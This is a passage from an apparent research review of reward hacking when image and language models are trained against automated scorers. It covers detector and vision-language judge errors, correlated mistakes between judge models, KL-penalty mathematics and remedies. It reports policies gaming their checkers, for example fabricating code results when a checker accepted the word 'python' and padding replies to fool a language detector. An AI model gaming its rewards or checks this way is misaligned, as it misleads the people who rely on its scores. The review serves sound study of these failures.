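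The rewarded pictures are good, unlike in adversarial exploitation, but the policy stops producing other good ones. An audit that looked only for bad pictures among the trained policy's outputs would miss this. There is little direct evidence of the effect. In the clearest example, from Zhang and Liu, one policy stopped drawing a purple bear as a toy because the detector rejected toy bears.

Several systems have nevertheless used GenEval as a reward. In *BLIP3o-NEXT*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) class it as a "verifiable" reward, along with text readers. They used GRPO to train a generator of about 3 billion parameters on GenEval, then tested it with the same evaluator. The model scored 0.91, above the 0.88 they list for Bagel (14 billion parameters) and the 0.87 for Qwen-Image (27 billion). But GenEval scored Qwen-Image 8 to 11 points too low, so a four-point lead is little evidence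 that the smaller model is better. The paper reports no human ratings of this comparison.

Much of the lead came from prompts about position, where BLIP3o-NEXT scored 0.92 and Qwen-Image 0.76. Part of that gain may reflect GenEval's rule for position, which requires a minimum distance between two objects. Kamath and colleagues point out that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the two bounding boxes overlap. A policy can therefore raise its score by leaving more space between objects, as well as by putting them on the correct sides. Chen and colleagues consider the design of the metric, rather than the learning algorithm, to be the central difficulty in reinforcement learning for image generation.

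### Splitting the prompt into questions

Kamath and colleagues replaced the detector with a vision-language model. Their new benchmark has 800 prompts, and half of its 40 objects lie outside COCO. Each prompt contains three to ten *atoms*, meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. Their evaluation method, Soft-TIFA, asks Qwen3-VL-8B one question per atom and records the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It then averages the N probabilities in two ways:

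AM = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

GM = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms that are correct in the picture. The geometric mean (GM) is meant to reflect whether the whole picture is correct, because one low probability lowers it more than it lowers the AM. For three atoms with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, the AM is 0.67 and the GM is 0.45.

Kamath and colleagues compared judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct picture above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%. VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt, reached 92.4% with the same model as Soft-TIFA and 91.2% with GPT-4o. TIFA, an older method that counts correct answers without using probabilities, reached 91.6%.

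These tests also gave better evidence of drift than GenEval's scores did, because AUROC does not depend on how many of a generator's pictures are correct. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. The decline began at a different point for each version, which subtler mistakes by newer generators wouldn't explain alone. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because answering a question about one object depends less on the look of the whole picture. Kamath and colleagues expect that it could also drift over a longer period.

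Soft-TIFA's scores err in the opposite direction from GenEval's. Human judges found that 31.0% of Gemini's pictures satisfied the whole prompt, while Soft-TIFA's geometric mean was 44.6. For Qwen-Image the figures were 26.8% and 33.8. The formula explains some of the gap. If a picture clearly fails one of a prompt's ten atoms, with a probability of 0.10, and the other nine stand at 0.95, the geometric mean is still 0.76, although a person would mark the picture wrong. Fixing the failed atom would raise the score to 0.95, so the inflation need not misdirect a policy trained on this reward, but anyone who reads the score as a success rate will overestimate how often the generator satisfies the whole prompt.

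### Better detectors and more lenient judges

Replacing detectors with vision-language models is not clearly an improvement. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) describes a GenEval-style evaluator built from newer parts: a current detector, a segmentation model, a depth estimator, and SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, for colours and materials. Together they have 1.24 billion parameters. On 600 pictures with three human labels each, the evaluator's agreement with the human labels was 0.72, measured by Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Of eight vision-language judges, only the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did better, with 0.74. Individual annotators reached 0.66, though against a noisier reference, the majority of just two other people.

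The evaluator's thresholds were set on 140 of those 600 pictures, which may make its results look slightly better than they should. Still, it accepted 85% of the pictures that people accepted, so a detector doesn't have to reject good pictures as often as GenEval's detector did with Gemini's.

Some of the false rejects may come from the confidence threshold rather than poor perception. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people count objects or parts of objects in 6,240 pictures from Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. A small detector trained on COCO, with its usual confidence threshold of 0.25, scored Qwen-Image 13.6 points too low on phones, chairs and traffic lights. With the best threshold for each object, the error shrank to 3.1 points. The researchers chose those thresholds on the same pictures, so this improvement is the most that tuning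 could achieve, but it suggests that the detector often found the objects with confidence below the fixed threshold.

Vision-language judges made large errors in the other direction. FLUX.2-dev often drew several signal heads on one pole when asked for separate traffic lights, and the human annotators accepted only 16% of its traffic-light pictures as countable. Three open models, Gemma 3n and two sizes of Qwen3.5, scored FLUX.2-dev 74 to 77 points too high on this object in their worst settings. The rule of one head per pole is strict, and two annotators agreed on only 86% of these pictures, so not every disagreement with the annotators is a failure of perception. Still, a generator trained on one of these judges would get full reward for the clusters of lights it already draws.

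Such errors can reverse a ranking. Of three generators, people ranked Qwen-Image first (92.0%), Z-Image second (71.3%) and FLUX.2-dev last (66.6%). The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 ranked FLUX.2-dev above Z-Image in all four ways that Li and colleagues used it. This result depends on the choice of objects, and removing traffic lights changes both the human ranking and the model's.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. After further training on labelled examples, the small detector scored phones 17.5 points and chairs 10.8 points too low, but traffic lights 42.2 points too high. Its overall score was only 4.6 points off, but its agreement with people on individual pictures was almost at chance (κ = 0.016). A policy learns from the scores of individual pictures, so a scorer like this could pass an audit that checks only averages and still be useless as a reward.

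### What CLIP cannot tell apart

CLIP's weaknesses were documented before these benchmarks. Winoground, a test that Thrush and colleagues published in 2022, has 400 examples, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one example, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". CLIP matched all the pictures and captions correctly in 8% of the examples. Guessing would give about 17%, and people managed 86%.

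This is probably because CLIP was trained to pick the right caption out of thousands of unrelated ones. The words "plants" and "lightbulb" are almost always enough for that, so their order hardly matters.

Counting and position have the same problem. Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval with CLIPScore. They chose the CLIP model that agreed best with people, which has about 1 billion parameters, and tuned a separate pass mark for each type of prompt. CLIPScore agreed with people slightly more than GenEval did on single objects and colours, but 22 points less on counting.

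Some of the loss happens in the image encoder, before any caption is involved. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched for *CLIP-blind pairs*, which are pairs of images with very similar CLIP embeddings (cosine similarity above 0.95) but clearly different embeddings in DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions (below 0.6). The differences, such as which way a dog faces, were often obvious to people. They sorted these differences into nine categories, and larger CLIP models improved on only two: "colour and appearance" and "state and condition". Orientation, counting and viewpoint remained difficult.

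Newer vision-language models have fixed part of this, if the developer asks about each requirement in a prompt separately. Elfatairy and colleagues tested pictures generated from prompts with positive and negative requirements, such as "a non-wooden bench". Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters reached a κ of 0.74 with separate questions, but only 0.48 when it judged the whole prompt at once. Six similarity and preference scores, including CLIPScore, did much worse, with a rank correlation with human judgment of at most 0.28, compared with 0.65 for the detector-based evaluator.

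Judges still handle negation poorly. Every judge agreed less with people, by up to 0.19 in κ, when asked whether the bench was non-wooden rather than wooden. Judges also still struggle to count fine details. In the audit by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 counted traffic lights correctly in 94% of the valid pictures but clover leaflets in only 60%, usually reporting too many. Claude Opus 4.7 counted the leaflets correctly in 57%. Four-leaf clovers are famous, so a model may report four leaflets because it expects them, just as text readers fill in damaged characters with what they expect.

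### When the auditor shares the fault

Developers often check a scorer, or a policy trained on it, with another model instead of people. This check works only if the second model makes different mistakes. *GenOlympiad* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much two models' mistakes overlap. Its automatic judge matched the majority of three annotators on 95.3% of 365 questions about generated pictures. Three vision-language models used as judges agreed with one another on more than 96%.

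If each judge were wrong 4.7% of the time, independently of the others, any two would agree on about 91% of the questions. They actually agree on more than 96%, so more than half of each judge's errors are also made by the other. This calculation assumes that all three are equally accurate, and some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the human majority was wrong. Still, a second judge would apparently miss more than half of the first one's mistakes, compared with about 5% if their errors were independent.

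Larger studies exist only for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Errors were somewhat more alike between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

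Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overrated less accurate models because it accepted the wrong answers they shared with it. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. GenEval underrates Gemini in a similar way, but because it fails to recognise an object.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are both right 90% of the time must agree often, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Their measure, CAPA, removes that part:

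κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to the options and averaged over the questions. The term c_exp is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but independent errors. If both models are 90% accurate on four-option questions, c_exp is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 / 3, or about 0.81. If they agree 87% of the time, κₚ is about 0.30. A κₚ of 0 means the models' mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means the models are functionally the same.

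Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of the correlation arises because better models score higher and also resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the 7B Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the 7B Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

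Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as capability rose, even between models from different developers. Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys could account for some of this trend, because where the key is wrong, two strong models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. When a model of 1 to 3 billion parameters labelled training data for one of 7 to 9 billion, the larger model gained more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after correcting for the difference in accuracy.

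*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one, so switching providers offers little protection. A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the commercial judge that Lee and colleagues used as a reward.

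Perception models that share components can also share errors. Tong and colleagues found that LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder, did badly on largely the same kinds of visual difference as CLIP. BLIP3o-NEXT builds its pictures from tokens derived from SigLIP 2, and Elfatairy and colleagues tested a version of it with an evaluator that uses SigLIP 2 to check colours and materials. Both the generator and the test could miss a distinction that SigLIP 2 doesn't encode.

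The overlap is sometimes hard to see. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports Soft-TIFA scores from Qwen3-VL-8B and from an "independent" judge, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. Using two judges is better than using one, but InternVL3.5-38B is also built on a Qwen3 language model.

Using the same model to guide generation and score the results does not always inflate the score. In EPIC, Qwen3-VL-32B reads the prompt and makes some of the checks that decide when a picture is finished. In a test with five random seeds, it also supplied the final Soft-TIFA scores, which rose from 36% for single pictures to 66%. When Mun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B make all the checks, in place of separate detectors and similarity models, the score in their main experiment fell from 71% to 64%. If the gain came mainly from satisfying Qwen's particular errors, this change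 should have increased the score.

People saw less difference than the scores suggest. In a blinded comparison on 200 prompts from another benchmark, 25 volunteers judged which of two pictures matched the prompt better and showed no significant preference between EPIC's pictures and single pictures from the same generator. Those prompts were less dense than the ones behind the large gains, so the two results don't contradict each other. Finding out how much of the 30-point gain is real would require people to judge the pictures that produced it.

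## What the mathematics predicts

The damage from a scorer's errors depends on how many there are, which an audit can count, and on how hard training pushes toward high scores. Simple mathematical models show how these two factors combine, but they rest on assumptions that real training often breaks.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, exactly one policy maximises it:

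π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all outputs, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Z cancels in the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities, so training multiplies that ratio by exp(score difference / β).

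Suppose 40% of a starting policy's outputs are correct and score 1, 59% are wrong and score 0, and 1% are exploits, meaning wrong outputs that the scorer accepts. If exploits also score 1, then at β = 0.1 the ratio of accepted to rejected outputs grows by a factor of about 22,000, and rejected outputs almost disappear. Exploits end up as 1/41 of outputs, or 2.4%, and lowering β further barely changes that share.

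If exploits score 1.2 instead, they gain an extra factor of exp(0.2 / β) over correct outputs. That is about 7 at β = 0.1 and 55 at β = 0.05.

| β | Correct | Exploits | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40% | 1% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 3% | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 6% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 16% | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 42% | 58% | 1.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 1.20 |

The proxy score increases with each row of the table, while the share of correct outputs rises to 93% and then falls sharply. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves have the same shape.

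Starting with few exploits protects the policy surprisingly little. Exploits outnumber correct outputs once 0.2 / β exceeds the logarithm of the initial ratio of correct outputs to exploits, which here happens at β = 0.054. If only one output in a million were initially an exploit, exploits would still outnumber correct outputs at β = 0.015.

Graded scores are therefore more exposed to exploits than pass-or-fail scores, which can't rank an exploit above a correct output. On a graded scale, an exploit can often score higher than an honest success. Hao and colleagues' settings amount to a β of 0.01 on the raw CLIP cosine. With that β, the probability of a picture with lettering that scores 0.33 would rise by a factor of about 150 relative to an honest picture that scores 0.28. Hao and colleagues capped the reward at 0.28, which removes this advantage.

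The code-writing models that Zhang trained on leaky test suites behaved much as the pass-or-fail case predicts. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new problems the models finished only 0.2 points behind models trained on stricter tests. The formula doesn't strictly apply to these runs because they had no KL penalty. Without one, every mixture of accepted outputs gets the same pass-or-fail score, so the mixture a model ends up with depends on the path training takes.

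Lee and colleagues got the opposite result in their safety experiments, where rounding their judge's score to 0 or 1 increased the harm that the judge passed. Pass-or-fail scoring helps only if the threshold falls between good outputs and bad ones.

The example leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- The exploit's score stays at 1.2. A real policy can improve its exploits, for instance by making painted words more legible.
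- The optimum includes outputs so rare that no actual training run would ever sample them.
- GRPO divides scores by their spread within the group, so if all the other outputs score 1, an exploit gets the same advantage whether it scores 1.2 or 1.002.
- A neural network learns ways of responding, not separate outputs. Suppose honest attempts succeed 40% of the time and a trick succeeds every time. If the policy can adopt the trick more easily than it can improve its honest attempts, training will favour the trick even under a pass-or-fail score.

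### Faults that the score ignores

Training preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs with the same score, because their score difference is zero and the exponential of zero is 1. A fault in an inherited blind spot should therefore end up about as common as it was among the starting policy's high-scoring outputs. Suppose 10% of all generated hands have six fingers, but 20% of the hands in the requested place do. Training on placement alone would then double the fault rate to 20%. A developer could estimate this rate before training by having people count the faults in the starting policy's best-scoring pictures.

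*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) predicts worse results when the things people value compete for shared resources. Its model describes the world as a set of attributes. People benefit from an increase in any of them, but a constraint limits how high they can all go, and the reward includes only some. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could still raise its reward by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one.

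Their example is a recommendation system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with diversity and well-being at 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. If the system shifts resources evenly from the first pair to the second, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, then falls back to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. The reward rises throughout.

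So an incomplete reward can do good for a while. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes the total below any given level. Roughly, moving any attribute far enough in either direction must make the world impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough.

The captioners that lost their grammar when trained on CLIPScore fit this model well, because a caption has limited room for words. Fingers and placement don't obviously compete, and the theorem doesn't cover attributes that can improve together. Hong and colleagues' results are similarly mixed, since malformed objects persisted under every reward while the smaller policy's overall realism improved.

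Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimisation becomes beneficial again if the system holds the unmentioned attributes constant. A KL penalty does this only crudely, because it penalises every change alike. Their other solution is for people to revise the reward as the trade-offs shift, which is impossible while the scorer stays frozen. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups their paper with others that propose limiting how strongly a system optimises a flawed objective.

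### What selection can achieve

When a developer uses a pass-or-fail scorer only to select outputs, a short formula gives the ceiling. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that the scorer accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is

c · t / ( c · t + (1 − c) · f )

A scorer with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones. If 40% of the policy's outputs are correct, the scorer accepts 36% of all outputs correctly and 6% wrongly, so 86% of the accepted outputs are correct. If only 5% are correct, it accepts 4.5% correctly and 9.5% wrongly, so just 32% of the accepted outputs are correct. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the scorer accepts something, but it doesn't change these percentages. To reach 86% in the second case with the same t,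 the scorer would have to accept only about 0.8% of incorrect outputs instead of 10%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on programming problems. On one benchmark, they drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model, used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the scorer, and checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of tests. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several of the models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of samples would have been enough to match it.

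Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption. A lower c reduces the share of accepted programs that are correct, even if the tests catch every model's wrong programs equally often.

They also found that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that experiment, even if computing was free. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where c is low and a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

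Scorers differ widely in how many wrong outputs they catch. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public code tests flagged 82% to 91% of wrong programs, while a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. Even if that model never rejected a correct answer, selection would raise the share of correct answers from 40% to only about 43%.

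With a graded scorer, choosing the best of more outputs is like raising the pass mark. The result eventually depends on how often correct and wrong outputs reach the top scores. In the example with exploits at 1.2, any pass mark above 1 accepts only exploits. According to a theoretical result of this kind described in *Checking the Checkers*, measurements with a few samples can't predict the ceiling because they contain too little information about the top scores.

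### When errors average out

Training can get past this ceiling because it applies the scorer repeatedly to a policy that has already changed. Suppose a developer trains the policy to reproduce its accepted outputs and then filters again, starting from 5% correct with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If the scorer's errors are independent in each round, the share of correct outputs rises from 5% to 32%, then 81%, then 97%. If the scorer always accepts the same wrong outputs and rejects the same correct ones, the first round removes everything it would reject, so later rounds accept every output and the share stays at 32%.

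Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the case of random errors for GRPO. A correct output earns an average reward of t and a wrong one f, so what drives learning is the difference J = t − f. In their simplified model, the share of correct outputs changes at the rate

η · (J / σ) · c² · (1 − c)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If J is positive, the policy approaches perfect accuracy, and noise only slows it down. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial noise produced the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

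This helps explain how a policy can become more accurate than its judge, as Kenton and colleagues' mathematics policy did before it began to exploit the judge. The judge only needs to be more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, even if it is less accurate than the policy.

The model also predicts that a policy that never produces a correct output can't learn to, because the rate is zero when c is zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that this sort of training can't reliably extend a model's abilities. But they treat each prompt separately, and real policies generalise across prompts. The image model that Zhang and Liu studied learned to place objects correctly on prompts where all 32 of its initial attempts had failed.

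Experiments broadly support the prediction that models can still learn despite random noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code, redrawing the errors during training. With up to 20% noise, the model's average result stayed within one percentage point of a noise-free run. At 30%, it stayed within about two points, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses at these noise levels.

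The kind of error matters too. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% accuracy with a clean reward, 47.8% when the reward wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers, and 46.8% when it wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect answers. J is 0.9 in both noisy cases, but the σ in the formula could explain part of the difference. On hard prompts most outputs are wrong, so false accepts add more variation to the scores than false rejects do, which slows learning.

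How much noise a policy tolerates also depends on what it learned earlier. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave some training problems wrong labels and never corrected them. Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph puzzles generalised worse once half or more of the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward stayed nearly as high as with correct labels, which suggests that it was memorising the wrong ones.

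*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that random noise is the wrong model for most scorers, because a deterministic checker makes the same mistake every time. A frozen perception model does too, since its weights do not change between rounds. Its errors can still average out in training if they have no pattern the policy can learn. For instance, the preference score HPS was close to guessing when choosing between clean and malformed pictures. Whether errors are deterministic therefore matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

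### Errors that a policy can learn

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding chosen errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. Their models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with the error-free checker.

In one set of runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of otherwise normal working and stopped improving too early. *Checking the Checkers* reports a final accuracy of 64.3% for this run, compared with 85.6% with the clean checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy wrote code that nobody ran and made up the result, rather than just adding the word to a normal answer.

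The reward was pass-or-fail, so the fixed-score example would predict only a small share of exploits. Training collapsed because the policy learned a whole way of answering, a possibility that example leaves out. Early in training, honest attempts earned a reward about one time in five, while answers containing code earned one every time.

Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* to predict which triggers are dangerous. It is the average advantage a perfect checker would give to outputs with the trigger, relative to other outputs for the same problem. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common ones with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to become rarer during training and did little harm.

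Another faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. The policy soon gave acceptable approximations nearly every time, after which all its answers earned the same reward and learning stopped. An image detector that can't tell seventeen coins from fourteen would create the same capability ceiling. A scorer's initial error rate is also a poor guide to how good the trained policy will be. When the checker accepted approximations on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start but trained a worse policy, especially with the larger model, because it taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

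False rejects were much less harmful. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. The smaller model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The larger one filled its replies with repeated English words that caused errors in the language detector. A policy can get around a false reject only if some correct output still passes. If the checker rejects everything of a certain type, as GenEval's detector did with toy bears, the policy has to stop producing that type.

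### Errors with heavy tails

Some errors can make a KL penalty completely ineffective. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy score into true quality plus an error and consider how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa et al. prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

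Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³, so a score above one million has a probability of one in 10¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of average score, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 50. The policy behaves like the starting model in 99,999 of 100,000 cases, so its true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

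They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

Most scores from perception models, including CLIP's cosine, IoU and any probability, are bounded, so they can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The raw classifier output that *RL-IF* uses as a reward has no upper limit, but GRPO's division by the group's spread would cap the effect of a single extreme score.

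Kwa and colleagues examined two language reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and both also appeared to have light-tailed rewards. A search for token sequences that the larger model scored highly found none with a score extreme enough to suggest a heavy tail. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by about 0.02 points.

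If errors are light-tailed, reward hacking must have another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest one, which is that quality and error are not independent. For example, a scorer might make large errors only on mediocre outputs and score all others exactly. Its errors could average zero at every level of quality, yet the outputs with the highest scores would nearly all be mediocre ones that it had overrated. Scorer drift could link quality and error in this way, because outputs far from a scorer's training data are harder to judge and more likely to be strange.

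### Is reward hacking unavoidable?

Clark and colleagues attribute the collapse of image generators to flaws in the reward, while Jena and colleagues attribute it to maximising the average score at all. The same formula helps with this dispute, because it gives the exploit an advantage of exp(score difference / β) over a correct output. The score difference comes from the scorer's flaw, and β from the restraint on the policy, so quality falls only if the scorer is flawed and the restraint is weak enough for the policy to exploit the flaw.

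Strong enough optimization reduces variety even when the scorer is perfect. Suppose ten excellent pictures are equally likely, and a perfect scorer rates one of them 0.01 higher than the others. With a penalty weight of β = 0.01, that picture makes up 23% of the optimal policy's outputs, and at β = 0.001 it makes up more than 99.9%. Jena and colleagues define reward hacking as this loss of variety. Without a penalty, the loss is unavoidable at the optimum, but with one, the optimal policy still gives some probability to every picture the starting model could draw.

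In 2022, Skalse and colleagues studied hacking in the sense of falling quality, asking when a proxy can never rise while the true reward falls. According to Aouad and colleagues, a non-trivial proxy meets this condition only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. No practical scorer does, so there is always some policy that exploits it. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find that policy. Kwa and colleagues showed that when a scorer's errors are independent and light-tailed, even the optimal policy under a KL penalty can be a good one.

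## Trials of remedies

A developer can counter reward hacking by restraining the policy more strongly or by reducing the scorer's errors. Specialised scorers such as ArtifactReward and TextPecker make fewer errors, and larger scorers usually do too. Researchers have also tried applying the restraint elsewhere, combining scorers, and retraining the scorer while the policy learns.

### KL penalties and early stopping

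Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the LAION aesthetic score as the reward and the names of 45 animals as prompts. The aesthetic predictor scores only the image, so a picture can score well without showing the requested animal. After training with the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues, which has no KL penalty, the model drew similar pictures for every prompt. With PRDP and a KL penalty weight of 10, the pictures became more attractive and still showed the requested animals.

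That comparison changes both the algorithm and the penalty, but PRDP with a weight of only 0.1 failed in the same way. As the weight increased, scores rose on HPSv2 and PickScore, two preference models that do take the prompt into account.

PRDP builds the penalty into its training target. For any two pictures from the same prompt, it trains the generator to change their relative probabilities by the factor that is optimal under the penalised objective.

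Liu and colleagues tested the penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a 2024 image generator, with three different rewards. In the table, DeQA rates image quality and ImageReward predicts human preference. Neither was used as a reward, and both scored images generated from a separate set of prompts.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the rewarded task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
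| GenEval | no | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text reader | no | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text reader | yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With GenEval and the text reader, the penalty preserved image quality and barely reduced the reward. With PickScore, quality ratings rose with or without the penalty, but without it the generator converged on a single style and produced nearly the same image from different random seeds. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

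Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had much less success with the penalty when they applied Flow-GRPO to Stable Diffusion 3 in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. PickScore rose from 21.70 to only 21.84 with the penalty, compared with 22.82 in their main Flow-GRPO run. They describe the coefficient as hard to set, because a large one blocks learning and a small one doesn't prevent hacking. But the penalised run was a baseline for their own method, and it may have been too short, since a penalty slows training.

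Early stopping is a simpler remedy, in which the developer ends the run before quality falls. This requires some measure of quality other than the proxy score, which is still rising at that point. Stopping also gives up later gains. In Ba and colleagues' run on CLIP alone, stopping before the preference scores fell would have missed more than half of the eventual gain in CLIP score. Liu and colleagues don't consider a penalty equivalent to early stopping, because a penalty can largely avoid this loss. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still reported a lack of statistical evidence that either penalties or early stopping reduces over-optimization.

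Both measures can limit adversarial exploitation, but neither helps the scorer detect anything new. In the earlier example of six-fingered hands, a strong penalty would keep the fault rate near its original 10% instead of letting it double, but no penalty would bring it below 10%. A penalty can't raise a capability ceiling either, because the scorer still can't tell fourteen coins from seventeen.

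### Staying close in noise or in images

DNO (direct noise optimization), the method that earned a high aesthetic score for a picture without the requested fly, adjusts only the starting noise. It restrains that noise to prevent reward hacking. Zhai and colleagues argue that the restraint should be applied elsewhere. A tiny change in the noise can produce a markedly different picture, and they prove that the distance between two noise samples doesn't control the divergence between the resulting image distributions.

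Their method, MIRA, minimises

L(z) = −r(x) + β · KL( p(x|z) ‖ p(x|z₀) )

where z₀ is the original noise, z the adjusted noise and x the resulting picture. The divergence is too hard to compute exactly, so MIRA estimates it from the generator's predictions during denoising.

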